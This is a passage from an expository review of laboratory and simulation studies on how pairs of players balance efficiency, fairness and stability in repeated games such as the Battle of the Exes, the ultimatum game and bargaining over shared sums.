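Defecting gains little in real time because the advantage lasts only until the other player reacts, which took about 0.6 seconds, or 1 per cent of the game. With the most tempting payoffs, mutual cooperation earned 10 points over the whole game, and a defector earned points at a rate of 18 per game against a cooperator. Earning at the higher rate for 1 per cent of the game added only 0.08 points. When the game was divided into eight stages, the other player couldn't respond for an eighth of the game, and defecting gained a whole point.

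Friedman and Oprea also provide evidence about stability that surprisal can't provide. When a player broke off cooperation with more than ten seconds left, the pair eventually resumed cooperating in 85 per cent of cases. Most pairs stopped cooperating at some point, typically with less than three seconds left.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is both efficient and equal, so the players only have to reach it and stay there. In a battle of the sexes, players who want equal shares must keep swapping who gets more, and without rounds they have to agree on when to swap. Zhao (2021), in *Taking Turns in Continuous Time*, compared play in separate periods with play in continuous time. With separate periods, players often took turns by switching every period. In continuous time they could respond faster, but they had many more possible strategies and no natural cue for when to switch.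 They generally switched one after the other, and the player who was getting less usually moved first.

Taking turns this way costs money. Suppose two people play the Battle of the Exes for a minute with flowing payoffs, and one of them is at the better shop. When the other gets tired of waiting and goes there too, both earn nothing until the first player leaves. If that takes 0.6 seconds, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each swap loses 1 per cent of the money the pair could have earned. Ten turns of six seconds each require nine swaps, so the pair's efficiency is 0.91. If one player keeps the better shop for the whole minute, the pair's efficiency is 1.

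Alternation and dominance are equally efficient when players choose in rounds, but in continuous time alternation, though fairer, is less efficient. Pairs can reduce the loss in efficiency by taking longer turns, but the waiting player then loses more if the partner never moves.

Zhao's remedy was a hybrid game that ran in continuous time but gave the players a signal at intervals. The signal had no effect on payoffs, but it greatly improved both coordination and turn-taking. If both players switch on the signal, neither has to push the other out, and they lose only the difference between their reaction times in a swap.

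Continuous play also makes surprisal harder to interpret, because the score depends on how often the analyst samples the record. For example, when the players in a long game swap every ten seconds, and we ignore the brief collisions, recording who is at the better shop once a second shows a change of winner in one transition out of ten. A first-order Markov chain then gives an average surprisal of 0.47 bits. Sampling twice a second gives 0.29 bits, and sampling ten times a second gives 0.08. The play is the same in each case, so surprisal scores from continuous games are comparable only if the sampling rates match.

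Continuous time does not guarantee equal shares either. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2010) had people play hawk-dove in continuous time for 120 seconds per period. When everyone belonged to a single population, play came close to the mixed equilibrium, in which all players have the same expected payoff. When the same people played in two separate populations, they moved towards the very unequal equilibrium in which one population plays Hawk and the other Dove. The players weren't in fixed pairs, so we can't compute dyad scores. But the result agrees with the theory for pairs, in which a difference between the players' roles makes an unequal convention easier to reach.

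### Humans and macaques who see each other reach

*Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies* studied pairs of players who sat face to face with a transparent touchscreen between them. Both could see the same red and blue targets and each other's hands. Each player had learned alone that one colour gave a larger reward, and the two had learned to prefer different colours. If both chose the same colour, each earned a bonus, so the player who preferred that colour got 4 units and the other got 3. If each chose their own favourite, both got 2, and if each chose the other's, both got 1. The humans received no explicit instructions about the payoffs. A unit was worth 1.5 euro cents to a human and a small amount of liquid to a monkey.

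The targets swapped sides at random, so players could also succeed by always reaching for the same side. The table shows what the main patterns would score over 200 rounds. A player wins a round when both players choose that player's favourite colour.

| Pattern | Average reward per player | Efficiency | Win-count fairness | Payoff fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking equal turns | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
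| Always the same colour | 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always the same side | 3.5 | 1 | about 0.90 | about 0.98 |
| Independent coin tosses | 2.5 | 0.71 | about 0.86 | about 0.98 |
| Each always their own colour | 2 | 0.57 | undefined | 1 |

Of the 19 human pairs, ten took turns, five settled on one player's colour, and four failed to coordinate. In two of those four, both players stuck to their own favourite. Three pairs reached the highest possible reward, one by taking turns and two by always choosing the same colour, so the most efficient pairs were not always the fairest.

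Answers to questions after the experiment suggest that understanding the payoffs mattered. Of the 20 people in turn-taking pairs, 14 understood them, compared with 1 of the other 18. This doesn't show whether understanding or turn-taking came first, because people who take turns see more of the possible outcomes, which makes the payoffs easier to work out.

None of the nine macaque pairs took turns at first, but all learned to coordinate. Five settled on one colour and four on one side. Their median reward in late sessions was 3.29 units, an efficiency of 0.94. A pair that always reaches for the same side is following a signal, because the random placement of the colours decides who gets more. Such a pair would score well on efficiency and fairness, and on stability too if we recorded the side it chose. By these scores alone, the four same-side pairs would look much like humans who had worked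 out a fair rule. To tell them apart, the experimenters measured how well one player's choices of colour and side predicted the other's. Both choices were informative in pairs that took turns, but only one was in the macaque pairs.

All five macaque pairs that settled on one colour chose the favourite of the monkey that reached faster. The faster player has already committed when the slower one acts, so the slower one does best by following. Among the human pairs that settled on one colour, the faster player sometimes chose their own favourite and sometimes their partner's. Seeing the other player's move can therefore help two players avoid a clash, and can also determine which of them gets less.

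The experimenters then trained two macaques with a human who switched between the colours in blocks of about 20 rounds. Both monkeys learned to wait and follow when the human was choosing the colour they liked less. When an opaque barrier hid the human's hand, they went back to choosing their own favourite colours. Play without the barrier was regular and well coordinated, but it depended on the monkey watching the human in every round.

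When these two monkeys played each other again, they took turns in long blocks in some sessions. In each round the faster monkey tended to get its favourite colour, and the slower one followed. Between blocks, there was usually a period when each monkey chose its own favourite, much as Zhao's players did when the one getting less moved first. The humans who took turns mostly switched colours together without missing a round, and the faster player was about as likely to lead the switch to the partner's favourite as to their own.

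## Experiments on dividing a sum, and on which requirement people put first

Two people dividing a sum of money can share it equally in a single round, so they don't need to take turns to be fair. This changes the measures of efficiency, fairness and stability.

If every agreement pays out the whole sum, efficiency is the agreement rate, the share of rounds that end in a deal. A pair that divides ten dollars in 40 of 50 rounds has an efficiency of 0.8, however it splits the money. If arguing costs money, or the sum shrinks with delay, the agreement rate overstates efficiency. A pair that always agrees but loses a quarter of the sum before each deal has an agreement rate of 1 and an efficiency of 0.75.

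Fairness is measured as the distance from an equal split. The simplest measure is the gap between the two shares, which is 0 for an even split and 20 percentage points for a 60–40 split. For two people, this gap equals *G*′, the version of the Gini coefficient that leaves out each person's comparison with themselves.

When a round fails, both players get nothing, and the analyst has to decide what payoff gap to assign it. This happens often in the ultimatum game, in which one player (the proposer) offers the other (the responder) a share of a sum. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum that way, and if not, both get nothing. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers on this game. On average, proposers offered 40 per cent of the sum and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers.

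The inequality measure in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* gives a rejected offer a gap of 0, the same as an even split, so a group can look fairer only because its members reject more offers. The average gap in its standard ultimatum game was 10.22 points. If responders in that game rejected 16 per cent of offers, the average gap among accepted offers was 12.2 points. The average gap across all offers roughly doubled, to between 20 and 21 points, when one side did not know the size of the sum. It is safer to compute the gap from agreements alone and report the agreement rate beside it.

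When players divide a sum, stability means that a division persists from round to round. Surprisal measures this poorly because it requires estimating too many probabilities. If the players split ten dollars in whole dollars, each round has eleven possible divisions plus disagreement, so a one-step Markov chain has up to 132 free probabilities, far too many to estimate from 50 rounds. The average change in a player's share between rounds is easier to compute, but it misses regular patterns. If two players take turns getting six of the ten dollars, each player's share changes by 20 points every round, although their play is perfectly predictable.

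### Equal tickets or equal money

Players may also disagree about which split is equal. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, had two people bargain over a hundred lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its owner a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize, which was 20 dollars for one player and 5 dollars for the other. If they made no deal, neither won anything.

Experimenters use lottery tickets here because bargaining theories are about utilities, which nobody can observe. A player who will get either a prize or nothing wants the best chance of the prize, whatever their attitude to risk, so the chance of winning can serve as the player's utility. A bigger prize only changes the unit of utility, and neither Nash's solution nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on units. Both predict 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes are and whoever knows about them.

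| Tickets to the 20-dollar and 5-dollar players | Expected money | Smaller share of tickets divided by larger | Smaller expected sum divided by larger | Share of the highest possible expected money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | $10 and $2.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 20 and 80 | $4 and $4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |

(The scores follow from the prizes. The highest possible total is 20 dollars, which requires giving every ticket to the player with the larger prize.)

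Roth and Murnighan varied which players knew both prizes and whether each knew what the other had been told. Agreements moved towards equal money mainly when the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes. That player gains from the equal-money standard but can argue for it only after learning the other's prize. Disagreements were more common when players were unsure what the other knew. So information that the theory leaves out affected both fairness and efficiency.

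According to Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, Roth and others showed in 1988 that equal money becomes less attractive to bargainers when the larger prize rises and the smaller one falls. Galeotti and colleagues point out that bargainers might be turning away from a worse equal division or towards a better unequal one. For example, if the prizes change from $20 and $5 to $40 and $4, the equal-money division pays each player $3.64 instead of $4, while the expected total from equal tickets rises from $12.50 to $22.

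### When the equal split costs money

Galeotti and colleagues separated the two by changing one agreement at a time. They recruited 112 people at the University of East Anglia, and each bargained in 22 situations, with partners redrawn at random before each one. On average, people met the same partner about one and a half times. Each pair saw two or three possible agreements and had two minutes to chat and click on one. If both clicked on the same agreement, it was binding, and if they ran out of time, both got nothing.

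In six of the situations, the pair could choose 40 points for one player and 120 for the other, the reverse, or an equal agreement. These situations differed only in the equal agreement.

| Equal agreement | Pairs choosing it | Pairs choosing an unequal one | No deal | Earnings as a share of the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 each | 94.6% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.98 |
| 70 each | 83.0% | 17.0% | 0% | 0.90 |
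| 60 each | 78.6% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 0.71 |
| 50 each | 46.4% | 42.9% | 10.7% | 0.72 |
| 40 each | 3.6% | 85.5% | 10.9% | 0.87 |
| 30 each | 7.1% | 80.4% | 12.5% | 0.83 |

When the equal agreement paid 60 each, pairs agreed 91% of the time but collected only 71% of the highest total. Disagreement accounts for 9 of the 29 percentage points lost, and the pairs gave up the other 20 by choosing equality. The agreement rate leaves out most of the loss, and total earnings alone don't show whether pairs chose equality or failed to agree.

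Most pairs were willing to give up some of the total for the sake of equality, but very few gave up Pareto efficiency. When the equal agreement gave each player 50, it was Pareto efficient, because the unequal agreement gave one player only 40. When the equal agreement gave each player 40, neither player gained by choosing it over the unequal one, and the share of pairs who chose it fell from 46 to 4 per cent. Average earnings per pair rose from 115 points to about 140, even though the equal agreement had become worse.

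Galeotti and colleagues also held the equal agreement at 50 each and raised the favoured player's payoff in the unequal ones. The share of pairs choosing equality fell from 71 per cent when the unequal agreements paid 40 and 70, to 46 per cent at 40 and 120, and 36 per cent at 40 and 240. If people had mostly wanted to avoid inequality, that share would have risen. Disagreement rose from 2 to 13 per cent, because each player had more reason to hold out for the better role.

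Many pairs used the chat to play rock-paper-scissors, typing their moves at an agreed second on the countdown, and let the winner have the larger payoff. The loser was free to refuse, but the players almost always followed the result. This is signal-following with a signal the players make themselves. A random choice between 40 and 120 points gives each player 80 on average, compared with 50 from an equal agreement. A fairness score for the round would be 40/120, or 0.33, although both players had the same chance of winning. In a game of many rounds, they could have taken turns instead.

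When only one unequal agreement was available, so that one player could only lose by moving away from equality, the players almost never used rock-paper-scissors. They also chose the equal agreement less often (35 per cent) than when there were two unequal agreements (40 per cent). This conflicts with Nash's independence axiom, under which removing an unchosen option should not change the agreement. Galeotti and colleagues think an equal agreement is more attractive as a compromise between two extremes. The evidence is fairly thin, because the overall difference only just reaches significance (p = 0.05) and is reversed in three of the eleven matched comparisons.

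These bargainers lost nothing by taking longer, provided they agreed before time ran out. Even with 80 points each on offer, pairs that agreed took 39 seconds on average, a third of the time allowed. If the payoffs had accrued from the first second, this delay would have lost them a third of the money.

### Paying for a dispute while it lasts

In *Concord and contention in a dynamic unstructured bargaining experiment with costly conflict* (Xue, Sitzia and Turocy, 2023), two players earn payoffs while they bargain over an odd number of equally valuable assets. Each can claim any of the assets and change their claims at any time. In each period, a player earns 1 for every asset that player alone claims and loses 1 for every asset that both claim. Unclaimed assets pay nothing.

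The efficiency score follows from these rules. If there are *D* assets, of which *c* are claimed by both players and *u* by neither, then

efficiency = (*D* − *u* − 3*c*) / *D*.

Each contested asset lowers the pair's total payoff by three units, because they lose the income from it and each loses 1 to the dispute. With five assets, two players who each hold two and both claim the fifth score only 0.4. If they both claim all five, they score −2. Payoff fairness, the ratio of the two payoffs, also means little when one of them is negative, but the difference between them still works.

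The odd asset makes a lasting equal division difficult. The players can split the five assets three and two, which is efficient but gives one player 50% more than the other. They can each take two and leave the fifth alone, which is equal but has an efficiency of 0.8. They can also take turns holding three. The simplest way is to swap halfway through, but the player who waits has to trust the other to hand over an asset at the right moment. Swapping more often requires less trust but more coordination.

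Theory does little to predict what people will do. Xue and colleagues show that efficient play with any division of the income can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and so can play with a lasting dispute. In their example with five assets and two periods, both players claim the same asset in the first period, and a player who doesn't claim it gets nothing in the second. A player who gives up the contested asset gains 1 immediately but loses at least 2 later, so neither gives it up.

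At any given moment in the experiment, most pairs had no contested asset, and that majority tended to grow over time. But most pairs contested an asset at some point. Xue and colleagues attribute the small losses to pairs having to settle claims without talking, including arranging to take turns. A sizeable minority of pairs lost a great deal. Average efficiency would therefore combine many pairs who lost a little while finding an arrangement with some who never found one.

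Xue (2017), an earlier doctoral thesis on similar bargaining, reports worse outcomes, with most participants entering costly "wars". The players who avoided them systematically took turns, and their results were fairly equal and efficient. The thesis also reports that conflict cost women more, whereas the later article found no systematic effect of gender. Both found that conflict cost less in pairs whose members differed in locus of control, the extent to which people believe they control what happens to them.

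### The same opponent in the ultimatum game

In a one-round ultimatum game, a responder who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero. The usual explanation for rejections is that people care about fairness. Slembeck (1999), in *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining*, argues that the fairness seen in these experiments depends on giving players a new partner each round, which prevents them from building a reputation. When Slembeck kept the same two people together, play was more competitive on average and disagreements were more frequent.

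A responder who will face the same proposer again has a selfish reason to reject a low offer. Suppose they are dividing ten dollars and the proposer offers three. Rejecting the offer costs the responder three dollars. If the rejection persuades the proposer to offer five from then on, the responder gains two dollars a round and is ahead after two rounds. The proposer can reason the same way and keep offering little until the responder gives in. Slembeck examined the pairs in detail and found a significant number of "tough" players alongside the "fair" ones that earlier experiments had found.

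Players need repeated rounds to achieve both efficiency and fairness in the Battle of the Exes, but not in the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, repetition gives each player a reason to hold out for more than an equal share. If both players held out, they would lose much of the money, so repetition can reduce efficiency.

Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2010), in *Learning (Not) To Yield*, contrast Slembeck's high conflict rates with play between changing partners. They had 128 students play 100 rounds in groups of four proposers and four responders, with new random pairs each round. The proposer offered a share of 10 points while the responder named the lowest offer they would accept. Offers averaged 4.97 points and responders' minimums 4.80. Judging from the players' earnings, pairs agreed in about 97 per cent of rounds.

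The share of players who chose the equal split rose through roughly the first half of the game and fell sharply near the end, mainly because responders lowered their demands once their reputation no longer mattered. The average offer over all rounds is almost exactly an even split, so it doesn't show either change. We should be careful about comparing the 97 per cent with the 84 per cent implied by Oosterbeek and colleagues' rejection rate, because everyone in this experiment had played an ultimatum game in a laboratory before and had 100 rounds to practise, which few players elsewhere get.

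Cooper and Dutcher (2025), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, pooled data from seven papers in which players changed partners. As responders gained experience, they accepted high offers more often and low offers less often.

A reputation for toughness does not always produce more conflict. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *Reasons for Conflict*, also found that people invest in such a reputation, but they point out that a player with a known reputation is easier to predict than a stranger. A proposer who knows that the responder will reject three dollars can offer five and avoid the loss. Whether fixed pairs waste more money than strangers probably depends on how soon each player believes the other. An agreement rate for the whole game can't show this, but a plot of the rate over successive rounds could.

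### Choosing which game to play

All the experiments above fix the rules and observe what people do. In *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory*, Zhong, Jacoby and colleagues (2025) instead let people choose between two sets of rules. They built eight two-player games with two choices per player, one game for each combination of having or lacking stability, efficiency and fairness.

Here, efficiency, fairness and stability describe the games rather than the play. A game is stable if it has exactly one Nash equilibrium. It is efficient if its payoffs are high, and Zhong and colleagues made a game efficient by doubling every payoff. It is fair if the two players have the same total payoff across all four possible outcomes. By this definition the Battle of the Exes is fair even if one player wins every round, because each player's payoffs add up to 5 cents.

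Zhong and colleagues recruited 310 people online. Each person played two games, six times each, then chose one to play six more times. A player's partner and role could change every round. Cooperation means any result other than zero payoffs.

| Other features of the game | Cooperation with several equilibria | Cooperation with one equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Efficient | 0.56 | 0.89 |
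| Fair | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Efficient and fair | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Nearly all of the improvement in cooperation came from having a single equilibrium. Without one, the players succeeded about half the time, the same rate as two players choosing by coin toss in the Battle of the Exes. Adding efficiency and fairness to a game that already had a single equilibrium raised cooperation only from 0.94 to 0.95, well within the margin of error.

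The choices between games went differently. In each comparison, one game had a feature that the other lacked. The table shows what share of people chose the game with the feature.

| Feature added | To a game with none | To a stable game | To an efficient game | To a fair game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.43 | | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Efficiency | 0.86 | 0.81 | | 0.88 |
| Fairness | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.72 | |

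People strongly preferred the efficient game every time. They chose stability by itself no more often than chance, although it nearly doubled their rate of success. They chose fairness by itself little more often, but favoured it in a game that was already efficient. The 301 people were spread across 12 comparisons, so each share is based on about 25 choices. The 95 per cent interval for the 0.43 runs from 0.22 to 0.65, so the table's results are reliable for efficiency but imprecise for most of the other comparisons.

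Doubling the payoffs is also a strange way to make a game efficient, because it doubles both what the players earn and the most they could earn, so the ratio of the two doesn't change. A preference for the "efficient" game is a preference for bigger payoffs, and the participants' bonuses depended on those payoffs. Zhong and colleagues accept that doubling may exaggerate the effect and plan to multiply the payoffs by only 1.5 in future.

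They also suggest that six rounds may be too few for people to judge what a game is worth in the long run. If successful rounds paid about the same in the stable game and the bare one, the stable game was worth almost twice as much per round, which is nearly the gain from doubling the payoffs. But players can see doubled payoffs in the table before they move, while they learn how often they will fail only by playing. This would explain why they chose doubled payoffs and ignored stability.

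Binmore's order of stability, efficiency and fairness is about which arrangements can last, not what people care about most. Zhong and colleagues describe it as an order of preference and compare their results with it. Their results contradict it in that sense, because people wanted efficiency first.

The cooperation rates don't test that argument either. All eight games have at least one equilibrium, as Nash proved for all finite games. The games that Zhong and colleagues call unstable lack a unique equilibrium, so two players can aim for different ones and reach neither. Binmore expects fairness to help in this situation. In a game with one equilibrium, players don't need fairness to choose between equilibria. The jump from 0.49 to 0.94 shows that people find the equilibrium when there is only one.

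The games with several equilibria are more relevant, and fairness did not help in them. Cooperation was 0.48 with fairness and 0.49 without it. This is weak evidence against Binmore, because a game's payoffs can add up to the same total for each player without any single result being equal, and players who changed partners couldn't take turns. In Galeotti and colleagues' experiment, pairs could see an equal agreement and talk about it, and many chose it as long as it was Pareto efficient. That fits Binmore's placing of efficiency before fairness, but the agreements were binding, so the experiment didn't test stability. A test of the whole order would have to offer the same two people an efficient arrangement that one of them could gain by breaking and a less efficient one that neither could, and then let them keep playing without enforcement.

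## Simulated players learning the games

People come to the laboratory with habits of taking turns and ideas about fair shares, so an experiment can't easily show how much of their play they learn during the game. Researchers who simulate the players know exactly what the players start with and how they learn. If turn-taking or equal sharing appears among simulated players that only repeat actions that have worked well for them, it doesn't require a sense of fairness.

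### Robots with reflexes and a memory

Freire and colleagues made simulated robots play the Battle of the Exes with the same payoffs and numbers of rounds as Hawkins and Goldstone's participants, using 50 pairs of robots for each version of the game. Each robot has two layers of control. The lower layer is a set of reflexes that steer it towards the rewards and away from the other robot. At the start of each round, the upper layer picks one of three actions: go for the better reward, go for the worse one, or leave the round to the reflexes. If it picks a reward, it switches off the reflex that pulls the robot towards the other reward.

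The upper layer learns by reinforcement, which means that an action becomes more likely if it pays more than the robot's current estimate. The only thing it remembers is the robot's own result in the previous round: the better reward, the worse reward or a tie. For each of these results it keeps a score for each action, and it chooses an action with probability

(the action's score + 1) / (the sum of the three scores + 3).

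All scores start at 0, so a new robot picks each action one time in three. After each round, the score of the action it took changes by 0.45 times the prediction error, but can't fall below 0. The prediction error is the payoff, plus 0.4 times the estimated value of the robot's new situation, minus the estimated value of its old one. If these estimates start at 0, getting 4 from the better reward raises that action's score to 1.8 and its probability to 0.58. Getting 1 from the worse reward raises that action's probability only to 0.42.

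Two robots alternate if each learns to go for the worse reward after winning and for the better one after losing. Under dominance, each learns to repeat its last choice. People used signal-following, especially when choices were simultaneous, but the robots can't learn this convention because they have no action for going to the top target.

Freire and colleagues searched for the learning settings that best fitted the human results. They also ran the robots with only one of the two layers.

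| Robot | Payoffs | Efficiency | Win-count fairness | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers | 4 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.09 |
| Both layers | 2 and 1 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 1.17 |
| Reflexes only | 4 and 1 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| Reflexes only | 2 and 1 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 1.25 |
| Learning only | 4 and 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1.16 |
| Learning only | 2 and 1 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 1.18 |

People who moved in real time averaged 0.84 for efficiency and 0.69 for fairness, and the robots with both the reflex and learning layers came close on both measures. When choices are simultaneous, the reflex layer has nothing to respond to, so the robots use only the learning layer. They then collect 46 per cent of the money, compared with 50 per cent for two players who choose by coin toss and about 70 per cent for people. This is probably because bigger payoffs raise an action's score by more, which draws both robots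 to the better target. Two players who each chose that target 64 per cent of the time, independently of each other, would also collect 46 per cent.

Matching an average is weak evidence that a model plays as people do, as the one-layer robots show. The learning-only pairs have a mean fairness of 0.50 and 0.61 at the two levels of stakes, almost the same as the 0.51 and 0.62 of people who chose simultaneously, although the robots lost far more of the money. The reflex-only pairs can't learn and share about as evenly as they would by chance, yet their fairness is also close to that of people playing in real time. A match on efficiency is less likely to happen by chance, since removing either layer cuts the score almost in half. But Freire and colleagues chose the settings to fit these same human data, so even that match is not a prediction. A better test would be whether the robots' fairness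 scores cluster at the same two levels as people's.

The robots differ most from people in stability. People's average surprisal was about 0.6, although the two studies may have calculated it differently. Freire and colleagues give the human figure for low-stakes real-time play as 0.61, while Hawkins and Goldstone report 0.71. If 0.61 is right, seeing the partner move made no difference to people's stability at low stakes, and the robots showed the same pattern, with scores of 1.18 and 1.17. If 0.71 is right, seeing the partner move made people less predictable, and the robots did not reproduce the change. The robots did reproduce the human result at high stakes, where they were more stable in real time.

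Freire and colleagues also varied the better reward from 1 to 32 times the worse one. The more the rewards differed, the more often the upper layer picked a reward instead of leaving the round to the reflexes. The researchers predict that people will also form conventions faster when the rewards differ more. The robots' response is partly built in, because a bigger payoff changes a score by more. A first payoff of 32 would raise an action's probability from 0.33 to almost 0.9. Only an experiment with people could show whether the prediction holds.

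### Players who invent their demands

In *Efficiency and Fairness Trade-offs in Two Player Bargaining Games*, Freeborn studies players who have to invent their own actions, whereas the robots choose from a fixed list. Two players repeatedly divide a sum of 1. Each names a demand, and if the demands add up to 1 or less, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

At first, a player can only invent a demand, which the computer draws at random between 0 and 1. The new demand joins the player's list with a weight of 1, and each time it succeeds, its weight grows by the amount it earned. Players choose from their lists with probability proportional to weight. The option to invent another demand always has a weight of 1, so players use it less and less. A player who earns about 0.4 a turn has a total weight of around 4,000 after 10,000 turns, so it then invents a demand only about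 once in 4,000 turns.

This can trap a pair in an unequal split. For example, once player 1 has learned to demand 0.7, player 2 earns nothing by demanding more than 0.3, and player 1 has no reason to demand less than 0.7. Nearly every pair also wastes some money, because two demands drawn at random almost never add up to exactly 1.

Freeborn ran the model 10,000 times for 10,000 turns each. Efficiency is the average share of the sum that the players collect. The printed formula for fairness is the average absolute difference between their rewards, which can't be right, because higher scores in the results mean fairer outcomes and purely random demands score 1.00. The scores fit a different formula: 1 minus the difference between the two players' average rewards over the whole run. (Taking the difference turn by turn would give random demands 0.83.)

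This measure can make wasteful play look fair, because the gap between two players can't be larger than the amount they collect together. A pair that collects very little therefore always scores high. If the players earn 0.20 and 0.05 a turn, their fairness is 0.85, although one earns four times as much as the other and their payoff fairness is only 0.25.

In the basic model, average efficiency is 0.78 and average fairness 0.81. Freeborn then tried five changes that affect how much players keep inventing. In the first two, players forget. Each turn, there is a set probability that one of a player's demands loses up to 1 unit of weight. Heavily used demands are more likely to lose weight in the first version, while all demands are equally likely to in the second. In the third, every weight shrinks by a fixed percentage each turn. In the fourth, the probability of inventing a demand stays constant,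 and in the fifth, players remember only recent turns. The table gives some of the results.

| Version | Setting | Efficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Forgetting used demands more | 24% of turns | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Forgetting used demands more | 40% of turns | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Forgetting all demands equally | 14% of turns | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Forgetting all demands equally | 34% of turns | 0.88 | 0.86 |
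| Constant rate of invention | 0.6% of turns | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Constant rate of invention | 3.2% of turns | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Limited memory | last 320 turns | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Limited memory | last 20 turns | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| No learning at all | | 0.33 | 1.00 |

A little more invention usually raises efficiency because it gets pairs out of traps, but it doesn't always make them fairer. If players forget rarely, and are equally likely to forget any demand, one of them may lose a high demand by bad luck before it is well established, and the other then takes most of the sum. With a low constant rate of invention, whoever finds a good demand first can keep the advantage.

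In a middle range, efficiency and fairness rise together. Beyond it, the players spend most of their time trying demands at random and learn nothing. Fairness keeps rising because neither player gets ahead of the other, but efficiency collapses. Two random demands exceed the available money half the time and otherwise add up to two-thirds of it on average, so players who never learn collect a third of the money.

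Forgetting used demands more often also directly discourages lopsided splits. If a player forgets in 24 per cent of turns, a demand that the player always uses loses 0.24 in weight a turn on average. A demand below 0.24 therefore loses weight faster than success can add it.

Freeborn concludes that such models can explain how ideas of fairness evolved only if real learning falls in the middle range. The conclusion is reasonable, but the trade-off outside that range depends partly on how fairness is measured, and a ratio of payoffs might show a smaller one. The model also covers only pairs with equal stakes and a single way of learning.

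### Selfish and fairness-minded learners

Freeborn's players and the robots learn only from their own payoffs. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) compare this selfish learning with a rule that also considers the partner's payoff. A strategy in their model sets the probability of choosing an action in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. A learner repeatedly compares its strategy with a slightly different one and switches if the new one does better.

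A selfish learner accepts a change that raises its own payoff. A fairness-minded learner sometimes judges a change by whether it raises the pair's total payoff, and sometimes by whether it narrows the gap between the two players' payoffs. The wider the gap, the more often it uses the second criterion.

One of their games is the hero game, a symmetric form of the battle of the sexes. The Battle of the Exes also meets the conditions for a hero game. When both learners were selfish, they often settled into a pattern where one player dominated. When at least one learner was fairness-minded, the pair reliably learned to alternate.

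An example from the Battle of the Exes, with payoffs of 4 and 1, shows how one such learner might be enough. Suppose player 1 always goes to the better shop. If player 2 goes there too, player 2 loses 1 cent and player 1 loses 4. A selfish player 2 would reject a strategy that collides more often, but a fairness-minded one would accept it, because each collision removes a gap of 3 cents. Player 1 then wins less and can gain by giving way in some rounds. McAvoy and colleagues trace a similar process in the prisoner's dilemma, where the fairness-minded learner accepts a loss at first but cooperates in a way that lets its selfish partner gain by cooperating.

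Both parts of the rule matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, learners who looked only at the gap between the two players' payoffs ended up with equal but low payoffs, while selfish partners exploited learners who looked only at the total.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete in a population, where rules with higher payoffs became more common. If learners had enough time, the fairness-minded rule took over in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, where selfish pairs often get stuck in inefficient equilibria. It couldn't take over in the hero game, because every selfish pair reached the highest possible average payoff. Dominance and alternation give a pair the same average payoff, so selection based on average payoffs doesn't favor either one.

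McAvoy and colleagues compare what the rules earn after a given amount of learning, so with long learning times, their comparison leaves out what players lose while settling who will win. Kuzmics and colleagues include these losses in their theory, in which identical players lose most of the gain from dominance while they fight over who will win. This difference explains the apparent conflict between the two.

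They also looked for fairness-minded learning in people, by reanalysing an experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Participants unknowingly played against a computer program that was either generous or extortionate, meaning that it kept most of any gains for itself. Against either program, a person earned the most by always cooperating, so selfish learners should have learned to cooperate with both. People cooperated in about 31 per cent of the first three rounds. By the last three, the rate had risen to 85 per cent against the generous program but was only 33 per cent against the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when participants knew they were playing a computer, which suggests that people were resisting an unfair partner rather than failing to learn.

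### Fair offers in very short games

In the ultimatum game, the players have different roles, so they cannot simply take turns making the offer. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, model a reduced version in which the proposer offers either half or 5 per cent of the sum and the responder simultaneously demands either half or 5 per cent. The deal fails only if the proposer offers 5 per cent and the responder demands half.

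Each player always goes high, always goes low, copies the partner's last move, or does the opposite of it. Players who copy begin by going high. Stability here means the evolutionary stability of a population of proposers and responders.

Suppose all proposers and responders copy, so that they split the sum equally in every round. A newcomer who always offers 5 per cent gets nothing in the first round, because the responder starts with a high demand. The responder then copies the low offer, and the newcomer keeps 95 per cent from the second round on. If δ is the probability of another round, the newcomer averages 0.95δ a round and the other proposers get 0.5. The fair population therefore keeps out newcomers who always go low only if

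δ < (1 − *h*)/(1 − *l*) = 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53,

where *h* is the high offer and *l* the low one. At this value a game lasts 2.1 rounds on average, so the "short" games that favour fairness are very short indeed.

Responders who always demand half do better, because a proposer who makes low offers to them never earns anything. Together with copying proposers, they can keep out newcomers who always go low, however long the game is. But no fair pair of strategies keeps out every kind of unfair newcomer. Mandal and colleagues also simulated populations that start unfair and in which new strategies occasionally appear. With 50 proposers and 50 responders, the population was fairer in the long run when δ was 0.3 (1.4 rounds on average) than when δ was 0.9 (10 rounds).

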